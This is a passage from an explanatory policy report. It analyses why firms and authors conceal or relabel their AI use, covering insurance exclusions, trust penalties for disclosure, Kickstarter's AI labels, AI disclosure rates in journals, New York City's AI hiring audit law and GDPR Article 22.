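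The experiments are still relevant to cases that settle, because lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. An alarm that would persuade a jury should also raise the settlement amount, but only if the patient's lawyer finds out about it. This gives a radiologist who overrode the software a reason to want its finding deleted. The experiments leave this problem out because every participant learns what the AI found.

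### How an insurance exclusion creates a gap

Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add three optional exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims such as injuries to customers. The exclusions were written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard policy forms many American insurers use.

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints the wording of three insurance exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to separate policies that cover harm from a firm's products or finished work. All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content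 or responses".

Suppose a company that sells boilers lets a chatbot answer maintenance questions, and a wrong answer leads to an explosion that costs a customer $500,000. A court would apply the same law and award the same damages if an employee had given that answer. The company's insurer would have paid in the employee's case, but if the policy excludes harm caused by AI, the company must pay for the chatbot's answer itself. If such an accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, the exclusion adds $10,000 a year to the company's expected costs, before legal fees.

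Coverage is less clear when an employee edits a chatbot's draft. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's guide, warns that the ISO exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Some insurers use broader wording. Haynes Boone, a law firm, quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the actual or alleged use of generative AI. The Berkley exclusion, quoted in part in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, extends to AI use "by any person or entity", so a supplier's software might be enough to trigger it.

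The ISO definition also leaves unclear whether software that marks a scan or scores a job applicant creates a "response". This ambiguity would matter a good deal if insurers copied the definition into malpractice or employment policies.

Exclusions also change who wants AI to come up in a lawsuit. An injured customer usually wants the insurer to pay, especially if the company is small, and so has a reason to blame poor supervision and leave the chatbot out of the complaint. The company also wants the insurer to pay, so it has the same reason to leave the chatbot out. The insurer saves money if it can show that AI was involved, and it can examine the claim closely before paying. An exclusion may therefore encourage a company to hide its AI use while making that use more likely to be found out after an accident.

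It is not known how many firms face such a gap. The co-founder of Testudo, a company that planned to sell AI cover, told Independent Agent that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. But in July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were using them. Most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI that September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Such a policy may well cover an AI claim as it would any other, leaving no gap, but a firm can't be sure of this until an insurer pays. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the head of the insurance broker Marsh calls for a more nuanced approach than a broad exclusion.

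Firms can also buy back some of the cover. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a separate policy for businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. For a firm that buys one, the liability gap becomes mostly the premium, which will usually be more than the average loss but is known in advance. Jones Day (2026) advises firms to check their other policies, since some AI losses may fall under cyber or professional cover.

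### False answers on an insurance application

Insurers can also ask about AI before they sell a policy. Under the general rule in American states, an insurer may rescind a policy if the applicant gave a false answer that was material, meaning the truth would have led the insurer to refuse the policy or charge more. Rescission treats the policy as if it had never existed. Some states also require the insurer to prove that the applicant meant to deceive it or that the false answer was connected to the loss.

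Rescission can cost a firm much more than an exclusion. If the boiler company has an AI exclusion, its insurer still pays when a visitor slips on a wet floor. If the company falsely wrote that it used no AI and the insurer rescinds the policy, the visitor's claim may be uninsured too. In the model, rescission works like a higher F, the added sanction for concealment, but no legislature has to enact it.

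If an insurance policy excludes AI, a firm has less to gain from lying about its AI use on the application, because the exclusion applies whatever the firm answered. It is more likely to be tempted later, when it has to explain how an accident happened. If the policy has no exclusion but AI users pay higher premiums, the firm has a reason to lie on the application. Managers may also answer a vague question such as "Do you use AI?" incorrectly by mistake, because they may not think of a spam filter or an employee's personal chatbot account.

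### An early test of how managers respond

Managers act on the liability they expect, which may differ from what a jury or insurer would impose. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,245 managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees. The survey ran in August 2019, years before chatbots became common at work, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest.

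Each manager read one of several short texts about AI. One described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law that would have required firms to disclose their AI systems and their effects to the government. Another stated that tort, employment and civil rights law already applied to AI. Others described California's new privacy law or the approach of the regulator for the manager's industry. A control group read about bias, safety and privacy with no mention of regulation. The managers then said in how many business processes they would adopt AI in the following year, from zero to ten or more.

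The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the proposed AI law lowered it by 0.55, or about 16%. Reading about the industry regulator had no statistically significant effect.

The reminder about existing law lowered planned adoption by at least as much as the proposed AI law did. Most of that existing law is technology-neutral, so on paper it adds no liability for using AI. Lee and colleagues suggest that managers were unsure how it would apply to AI, so being reminded of liability made them cautious. If so, firms may avoid AI even where the law treats it no differently, and repealing AI-specific rules might not change that.

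Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a later summary by the same researchers, stresses that the survey measured managers' intentions, not their behaviour. The survey also gave managers no way to report that they would use AI without disclosing it. It is therefore evidence only of plans to abandon AI, and can't show whether liability leads firms to conceal their use of it.

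### When the gap is positive, zero or negative

Buying the software can lower a hospital's total liability even though jurors treat an overridden alarm more harshly. Suppose the software catches some of the bleeds that a radiologist would otherwise miss. Taking the individual answers at face value, each of these bleeds carries a 56.3% chance of losing a lawsuit without the software. With it, the chance rises to 72.9% for bleeds the radiologist still misses and falls to zero for those the radiologist corrects. The hospital's total liability therefore falls if the radiologist heeds more than about 23% of the correct alarms, or 39% using the twelve-juror figures.

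This calculation assumes that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. It also leaves out bleeds that a radiologist misses because the software wrongly cleared the scan. But it shows that a hospital could have good reason to adopt the software and still wish, after a particular mistake, that nobody could see what the software had found.

AI involvement can also reduce liability for a given mistake. When the AI missed the brain bleed too and participants knew that only 1% of the scans it cleared were abnormal, 34% sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but it could explain the smaller one in the cancer case. A radiologist whose software made the same mistake would want the jury to know that, along with the software's error rate.

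A hospital might therefore want to produce its AI records in some lawsuits and withhold them in others. A count of hospitals that openly use AI would miss this concealment.

Failing to use AI could eventually count as negligence. The law compares a defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, and what is reasonable changes with technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a well-known American case, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios, which would have brought them weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

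A patient could make a similar argument against a hospital that did not use a cheap, accurate scan reader. Tobia and colleagues predict that the legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as AI becomes more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. None of these experiments included a doctor accused of failing to use AI, so it is unclear how close jurors are to accepting the patient's argument.

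If courts accept that not using AI can be negligent, the incentive to conceal would shift to hospitals that don't use it. But an insurer could still exclude AI from a hospital's policy, leaving the hospital to face uninsured claims if it used AI and negligence claims if it didn't.

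## What an AI label costs in the market, and who applies it

The employer in the model still hid its AI use when the liability gap was set to zero, because it expected to lose applicants by disclosing it. This disclosure penalty is easier to measure than the liability gap. Researchers can show people the same work with and without an AI label and compare their reactions. They can also study how sales changed when a platform began to require labels.

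### Experiments on trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*, from the Eller College of Management, reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants and that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

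Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a law that makes everyone disclose wouldn't necessarily protect firms from losing trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people see AI use as a departure from how the work ought to be done.

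Participants lost even more trust when a third party exposed the AI use. Exposure therefore works like an extra penalty for concealment that customers impose without any law. But to change the employer's decision when there is no liability gap and the chance of detection is 10%, exposure would have to cost the employer 150, compared with 20 for disclosing. Customers who withdraw 16% to 20% of their trust after an honest disclosure can't withdraw 7.5 times as much after an exposure, because that would be more than all of it, although lost business need not be proportional to lost trust.

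Disclosure can also raise trust, as it did in an experiment with research abstracts described in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026). Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about whether a machine had written the text, and a disclosure removed that suspicion. Readers rated human-written abstracts edited by AI highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust.

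The results may differ because people assume different things about unlabelled work. An AI label counts against work they assumed a person did, but if they already suspected AI, a label disclosing only light editing reassures them. If so, the penalty should shrink as more people come to assume AI use, though the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* lists whether this will happen as an open question.

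### The Kickstarter rule

*How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) measures how much money an AI label costs, which trust ratings don't show. It uses data from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where creators receive the money pledged only if their project reaches its funding goal. On 29 August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to say whether and how they had used AI. It shows their answers on the campaign page under the heading "Use of AI".

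Wang and Liang used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. Directly comparing campaigns that disclosed AI use with those that didn't would have mixed the effect of the label with differences in project quality. Wang and Liang classified a campaign as AI-related, both before and after the rule, if its title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". All other campaigns formed the control group. A general slump in crowdfunding would affect both groups, so subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels it out. The remaining difference measures the effect of the rule, provided that the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did in the year before the rule.

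The sample contained 35,832 campaigns that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. AI-related campaigns raised about 25% more than otherwise similar campaigns before the rule and about 25% less after it. Relative to the control group, their funding fell by 39.8% (0.75 / 1.25 ≈ 0.60) and their number of backers by 23.9%. Their chance of reaching the goal fell by 5.7 percentage points.

Many of the AI-related campaigns did not disclose AI use. Of the 20,514 campaigns that ended after the rule took effect, 1,220 disclosed AI use, and 1,185 of those contained one of the search terms. If AI-related campaigns were as common after the rule as in the whole sample, there were about 3,060, and roughly three in five had no disclosure. Some didn't need one, because a creator can mention AI without having used it. Others may have broken the rule, although Kickstarter can suspend a project for that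 and bar creators who misrepresent their AI use from submitting new ones.

Wang and Liang found that campaigns that actually disclosed AI use raised about 63% less than matched campaigns. One would expect this larger gap if only labelled campaigns lost money. But this comparison is less reliable, because creators who disclosed may have differed from those who did not.

Parallel trends before the rule also can't rule out another change that happened at the same time. The data would look much the same if backers turned against AI-made art in late 2023, or if cheap AI tools led to many weak campaigns. Given the experiments on trust, the penalty is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

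Wang and Liang also used a language model and a sentiment tool to classify the wording of the disclosures. They then ran four online experiments in which they changed one feature of a real disclosure at a time. The table shows both sets of results.

| Feature of the disclosure | Funds raised, compared with disclosures without it | Willingness to pledge in the experiment (1 to 7), with and without it |
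|---|---|---|
| AI produced most of the output | 55% less | 1.9 and 4.6 |
| Specific about how the creator used AI | About twice as much | 4.8 and 3.2 |
| Personal and honest in tone | About twice as much | 4.3 and 2.7 |
| Very enthusiastic | 40% less | 3.2 and 4.6 |

The Kickstarter figures alone are weak evidence, since creators who explain their AI use well may also run better campaigns. The experiments don't have this problem, but they were small, with 266 participants in the main analysis. They also had no version without a disclosure, so they show which wording does the least harm but not whether any wording is harmless. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that every wording does some harm.

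Participants considered creators less competent when AI had done most of the work. Enthusiasm backfired because it made participants suspect "AI washing" (exaggerated claims about AI).

### When AI attracts money

Before Kickstarter's rule, campaigns that mentioned AI raised more money than others. Disclosing AI use can therefore benefit a firm, and when it does, the firm gains by overstating its use of AI.

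US authorities have brought several cases over such claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. The Commission said Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to help choose investments, when it had no such capability. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

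Investors like AI because it promises to replace expensive labour. Customers who believe they are paying for a person's skill may dislike it for the same reason. A design agency could truthfully tell its investors that AI does most of the drawing and say nothing about it to its clients. The two audiences' different tastes would be enough to explain this, even if using AI made no difference to the agency's liability, though it would look like evasion. A difference between a firm's public and private statements therefore points to liability only if the audiences for both are the same or have similar tastes.

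The law against overstating AI is mostly ordinary fraud law, which treats a lie about AI like a lie about revenue. It also gives a careful firm a reason to say less about AI, since a vague boast can turn out to be false. So a firm that stops mentioning AI in its investor materials may be correcting an exaggeration instead of hiding anything.

### Labels that the law requires

Kickstarter relies on creators to report their own AI use. Legislatures can also put duties on the developer of the AI tool or on the platform that distributes its output.

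Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that deployers must clearly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Luxembourg's business federation, FEDIL, gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

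The EU's simplification package of July 2026 delayed the marking duty only for older systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, while developers of older systems had until 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the delay doesn't extend to the other transparency duties, such as those for deepfakes. Content already in circulation before August doesn't need to be marked retroactively.

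China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, also give platforms a role. Services that generate content must add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata, and if they find signs of AI in a file that has no label or declaration, they must tell viewers that AI is suspected.

When the developer's software marks its output automatically, the detection probability in the model rises without any inspections, because anyone with the right software can find the mark. Hiding AI use also becomes more deliberate, since the deployer has to remove the mark instead of just saying nothing. But some marks are easy to remove. A screenshot discards a file's metadata, and retyping or paraphrasing removes many signals hidden in text.

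The EU's deadline for older systems passed only this month, so it is too early to judge compliance there. Scientific publishing has a longer record, because publishers began requiring disclosure in 2023. Researchers can also estimate AI use from the papers themselves, whether or not the authors disclose it.

### Disclosure in scientific papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI in writing, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text was available to the study, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed the use of AI in writing. The disclosure rate was 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, up from 0.01% two years earlier.

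To estimate actual use, they counted the adjectives in 5.2 million abstracts. AI systems overuse certain words, so the mix of words in a large group of abstracts indicates how much of the text came from AI. Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1% of abstracts by people and 21% of abstracts by AI. If it appears in 5% of this month's abstracts, the best estimate is that AI wrote a fifth of them, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. The real method uses all the adjectives and finds the AI share that makes their observed frequencies most likely.

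By this measure, AI use in the first quarter of 2025 was about 40 times as common as disclosure, which implies a usage rate of roughly 17%. Liang et al. (2025), who developed the method, found signs of AI in up to 22% of computer science papers.

The estimate can't distinguish a few abstracts that AI wrote from many that AI lightly polished. It may also count formulaic technical prose, or the style of authors writing in a second language, as AI text. He and Bu checked it against three other methods. It correlated well with two of them (0.94 and 0.98) and less well with an online detector (0.66). A high correlation shows that the methods agree on the trend, but they could still disagree on the level.

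AI use also grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one, which suggests that having to disclose AI use didn't lead many authors to abandon it. This is less of a failure than the paper's title implies, because a disclosure rule is not meant to stop authors from using AI.

The ratio of 40 to 1 is probably too high for papers whose authors are asked directly to disclose. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, searched a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles, including paywalled ones. Of those published in 2025, 3.7% disclosed AI use in writing. The rate was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript. It was 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley, and zero at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar suggests that He and Bu found so few disclosures because they used mostly open-access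 copies and so missed many of Elsevier's articles.

If 17% is about right for engineering too, a disclosure rate of 3.7% would mean AI use was about five times as common as disclosure. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples, but data from cancer research suggest a similar ratio.

### Checking papers one at a time

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI detector on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. They also ran it on 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and it wrongly flagged 40 (0.22%). At that rate, only about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. The true number could be higher if scientists have picked up words common in AI-generated text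 and now use them unaided.

In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged the abstracts of 36% of manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions. At least three quarters of the flagged manuscripts therefore had no disclosure. infoDOCKET's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* (2025) also puts the share of authors who disclosed below 25%, although the publisher required disclosure at submission.

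The gap was wider at the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 7,251 articles published from January 2022 to March 2025. It flagged 195, and only six of those (3.1%) disclosed the use of AI for writing. In the months before ChatGPT became popular, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all articles, that would account for about 70 of the 195 flags, and the disclosure rate among the rest would still be only about 5%.

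The detector also missed some AI use, flagging only six of the fifteen articles that disclosed it. It may catch only 40% of AI-assisted articles, or the other nine may have contained too little AI text to reach its threshold of 10%. These misses don't affect the 3.1% disclosure rate as long as the detector is equally likely to miss AI-assisted articles whether or not they disclose AI use.

That assumption looks doubtful in economics. *AI and the research assistant* found that about one in eight working papers flagged for AI-like prose disclosed AI use, and only one in seven papers that disclosed AI use were flagged. About four in five disclosures concerned tasks such as coding or data analysis, which leave no trace in an introduction. Economists may disclose using AI for code but not for prose. If so, comparing detected AI writing with disclosures of every kind would overstate how often they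 disclose AI-assisted writing.

### Where most authors disclose

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI disclosures in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let them disclose it in a submission checklist or in the paper.

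Computer scientists may have less to fear from disclosing AI use, since their colleagues build these tools and use them daily. They also had an obvious place to disclose it. The data can't separate these explanations, but they show that disclosure can be higher even when detection is unlikely.

A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee informative disclosures. In a survey of 109 computer scientists, respondents thought disclosure was most necessary when AI generates synthetic data, helps to develop theories or proposes hypotheses, and rarely necessary when it improves readability. But 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing, and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Authors may use AI more often for editing, or they may admit to the uses least likely to count against them. Ninety-five unrelated ICLR submissions contained the same word-for-word statement that AI had played no part in the ideas,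 methods or experimental design. A detector classified that statement as AI-written.

An author who used AI to plan an experiment but disclosed only "language polishing" has met the formal requirement and left out what readers most wanted to know. This resembles relabelling more than concealment, and anyone counting disclosures would record it as compliance.

### Silence without a liability gap

Scientists are responsible for errors in their papers whether or not AI helped to write them. A journal may penalise an author for not disclosing AI use, but disclosing it adds little or no legal liability. Liability therefore can't explain much of the non-disclosure among authors whose manuscripts the detector flagged. At least three quarters of them at the cancer journals, and more than nine in ten at *JAMA Network Open*, did not disclose AI use.

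Authors may not disclose AI use because they fear how others will judge them. He and Bu suggest that authors worry about doubts over their originality and harsher treatment by reviewers, and the experiments on trust suggest that this worry is reasonable. In the cancer journals, editors rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text before peer review substantially more often than other manuscripts. Those manuscripts may have been worse, but an author who notices the pattern has little reason to disclose AI use.

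Some of the nondisclosure is probably innocent. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes a copy-editing exception to disclosure rules as an emerging standard among publishers, so many authors whose text shows signs of AI may have had nothing to disclose. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that when the rules are vague, even honest authors report less when in doubt, because they compare themselves with someone who let AI write everything and conclude that their own use was minor. Loi has no data on how often this happens.

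The differences between publishers suggest that many authors are not determined to hide their AI use. An engineer probably fears much the same reaction from colleagues whether a paper appears with Elsevier or Wiley, but disclosure was five times as common at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. In He and Bu's sample, two thirds of the disclosing papers came from journals with AI policies, about the same as the share of journals that have one. A policy alone therefore seems to have little effect on disclosure, but a specific request gets some authors to disclose. Most of the gap between AI use and disclosure remains even then, and authors who stay silent when asked are more likely to be concealing their AI use.

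Firms could disclose AI use more often than scientists do, because they have compliance staff whose job is to find out which rules apply. They could also disclose it less often, because they have more money at stake and more control over the records that would reveal it. To measure the effect of liability, researchers therefore need the nondisclosure rate among similar firms that must disclose AI use but face no extra liability for it. Only nondisclosure above that rate could be due to the liability gap.

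## Human review as a way out of the legal definition

Many AI laws apply only if the software's output carried enough weight in a decision, whereas journals simply ask authors whether they used AI. A firm can change how much weight the output carries, or merely how it describes that weight, while keeping the same software. For example, it might route scores through a recruiter before sending rejection emails and maintain that a person decided. Uber similarly argued in 2016 that its test cars weren't autonomous because someone was monitoring them. In the model, adding a nominal reviewer benefited the employer whenever the liability gap was large.

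### New York City's bias audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

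The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In the city's example, a tool advances 48% of men and 47% of women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of about 0.98. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes the figures may keep using a tool with a very low ratio.

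Publishing the audit can still be expensive, because anyone considering a discrimination lawsuit can read it. Wright and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Null Compliance* that a year of daily fines would total at most $547,500, and note that a federal action or private lawsuit could cost much more. Most of the liability gap may therefore come from discrimination law, with the audit supplying the evidence.

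The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, later defined that phrase by rule. A tool meets the definition only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

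A score that makes up 30% of a hiring decision substantially assists it in ordinary English, but not under the rule if an interview makes up 35%. Even a score that makes up half the decision doesn't meet the definition if an interview makes up the other half, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered an employer's use of output to "modify" a human conclusion. The final rule mentions only overruling, so it may not cover a score that moves someone from third to ninth on a recruiter's list. But the department widened the technical part of the definition by dropping a condition about how developers refine their models.

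For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Civil society groups had wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test, predicting that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt.

### Weight on paper and in practice

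The rule doesn't specify how to measure weight, and comparing the percentages assigned to each score can be misleading. Suppose an employer adds 40% of the software's score to 60% of a recruiter's rating, both out of 100, so the recruiter nominally counts for more. The software's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while the recruiter gives almost everyone about 70, with a standard deviation of 5. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.4 × 20 = 8 points for the software and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for the recruiter. If the two ratings are unrelated, the software accounts for 64 / (64 + 9), or 88%, of the variance in the totals. It largely determines who gets the job, yet the employer can say that it counts for less than the recruiter.

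The employer in the running example would have a weaker argument. Its software ranks 2,000 applicants and recruiters interview the top 50, so the other 1,950 lose their chance because of the score alone. The city's guidance treats screening at any stage as an employment decision. A lawyer quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* makes the same point about a tool that leaves only 30 résumés for people to read. Another lawyer quoted there says recruiters often don't read the lowest-ranked applications.

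Employers can also stay outside the definition by using the tool earlier in hiring. The guidance exempts software that searches a résumé bank or chooses whom to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied for a particular job yet. An employer could therefore let AI choose whom to invite and have humans handle every later step.

Paul White, an auditor, told Fleischer-Black that several clients had put aside their audits after the city issued its final rule in April 2023, on the grounds that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. The weight test had already appeared in the 2022 draft, so the final rule probably confirmed a way out these clients had already noticed. White's account doesn't show whether they changed their hiring or had always treated the scores as a minor factor.

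In the model, an employer had to pay for a reviewer. Most employers already have recruiters who could do the reviewing, so relabelling may cost little more than a lawyer's memo on why the tool falls outside the rule.

### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students covered 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates or ranked among the top internship providers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

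Nobody outside these firms knew how many of the 267 employers used a tool that met the definition, so we can't conclude that about 95% broke the law. If 10% used one, about 27 needed an audit and roughly half of those complied. If 75% did, about 200 needed an audit and only 7% of those complied.

An outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer broke the rule or was never subject to it, a problem Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. They list seven possible explanations, which have quite different legal consequences.

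| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the definition |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
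| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not by doing that, but it must still post the audit |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires a conspicuous place |

Withholding a finished audit is the only clear case of deliberate concealment. When an employer decides it is exempt, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is right or is relabelling its AI use to fall outside the legal definition. They have much the same problem with state agencies that compile inventories of their own AI systems.

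Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. These replies confirm that exemption is a common explanation, but these 26 employers may not be typical, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law would have had little reason to answer.

A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, reported in *Auditing the Audits*, had also found only 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The paper cites an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may only store and sort applications, so the gap between 2% and 98% isn't a violation rate either.

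### Audits that employers paid for and withheld

The contents of the published audits give more evidence of motive. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. One employer took down an audit that had reported ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

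An employer that worried only about applicants disliking AI would have the same reason to withhold a good audit as a bad one. If employers mainly withhold bad audits, they are probably worried about what the figures show. They might fear a discrimination lawsuit or the embarrassment of appearing biased, and the data can't show which.

The Hartford and Frito-Lay, two of the first five companies whose audits Fleischer-Black examined, were exceptions to this pattern and published some ratios below 0.8. Both had small groups of applicants, and The Hartford's auditor warned that its ratios might be "volatile or meaningless". An employer may find a poor ratio easier to publish when it can attribute the result to a small applicant group.

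### What the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

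The 17 potential violations among 32 companies don't show what share of employers broke the law, because one company can have several and the Comptroller didn't call them confirmed violations. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits and so have an interest in stricter enforcement, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published audits. The comparison therefore measures how carefully the city checked employers that had disclosed their tools. It doesn't show how many of the employers that disclosed nothing should have done so.

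An employer that disclosed nothing faced little risk of enforcement. The city relied on complaints, but applicants who receive no notice usually don't know they have anything to complain about. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department. The department has agreed to improve its handling of complaints and its checks of published audits, but it declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but null compliance would make such evidence hard to see.

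Employers that stay silent about using these tools are therefore likely to remain hard to detect. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the New York City Council separately ordered a study of how the tools affect employees.

### Employers that stopped using the tools

Some employers gave up their AI hiring tools even though the city had brought no enforcement actions. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the employment lawyer Michael Schulman said people had told him they were giving up AI they had previously used. Some of his clients feared that their candidates would become less diverse without it, because firms in fields such as private equity had often hired through alumni networks and word of mouth.

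One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. A lawyer interviewed by Fleischer-Black had heard companies discuss doing the same but didn't know whether they had done it.

These accounts show that some employers abandon their tools, but not how often. Fear of fines is an unlikely explanation because the city did so little to enforce the law. The cost of an audit, the risk of publishing unfavorable results and general caution all seem more plausible. Any of these could be enough to make an employer drop a tool that saves only a little time.

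### "Solely automated" decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A firm relying on contract or consent must still offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. The maximum fine for a violation is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

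Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would have offered a wider way out than New York's rule because one person clicking "approve" would be enough.

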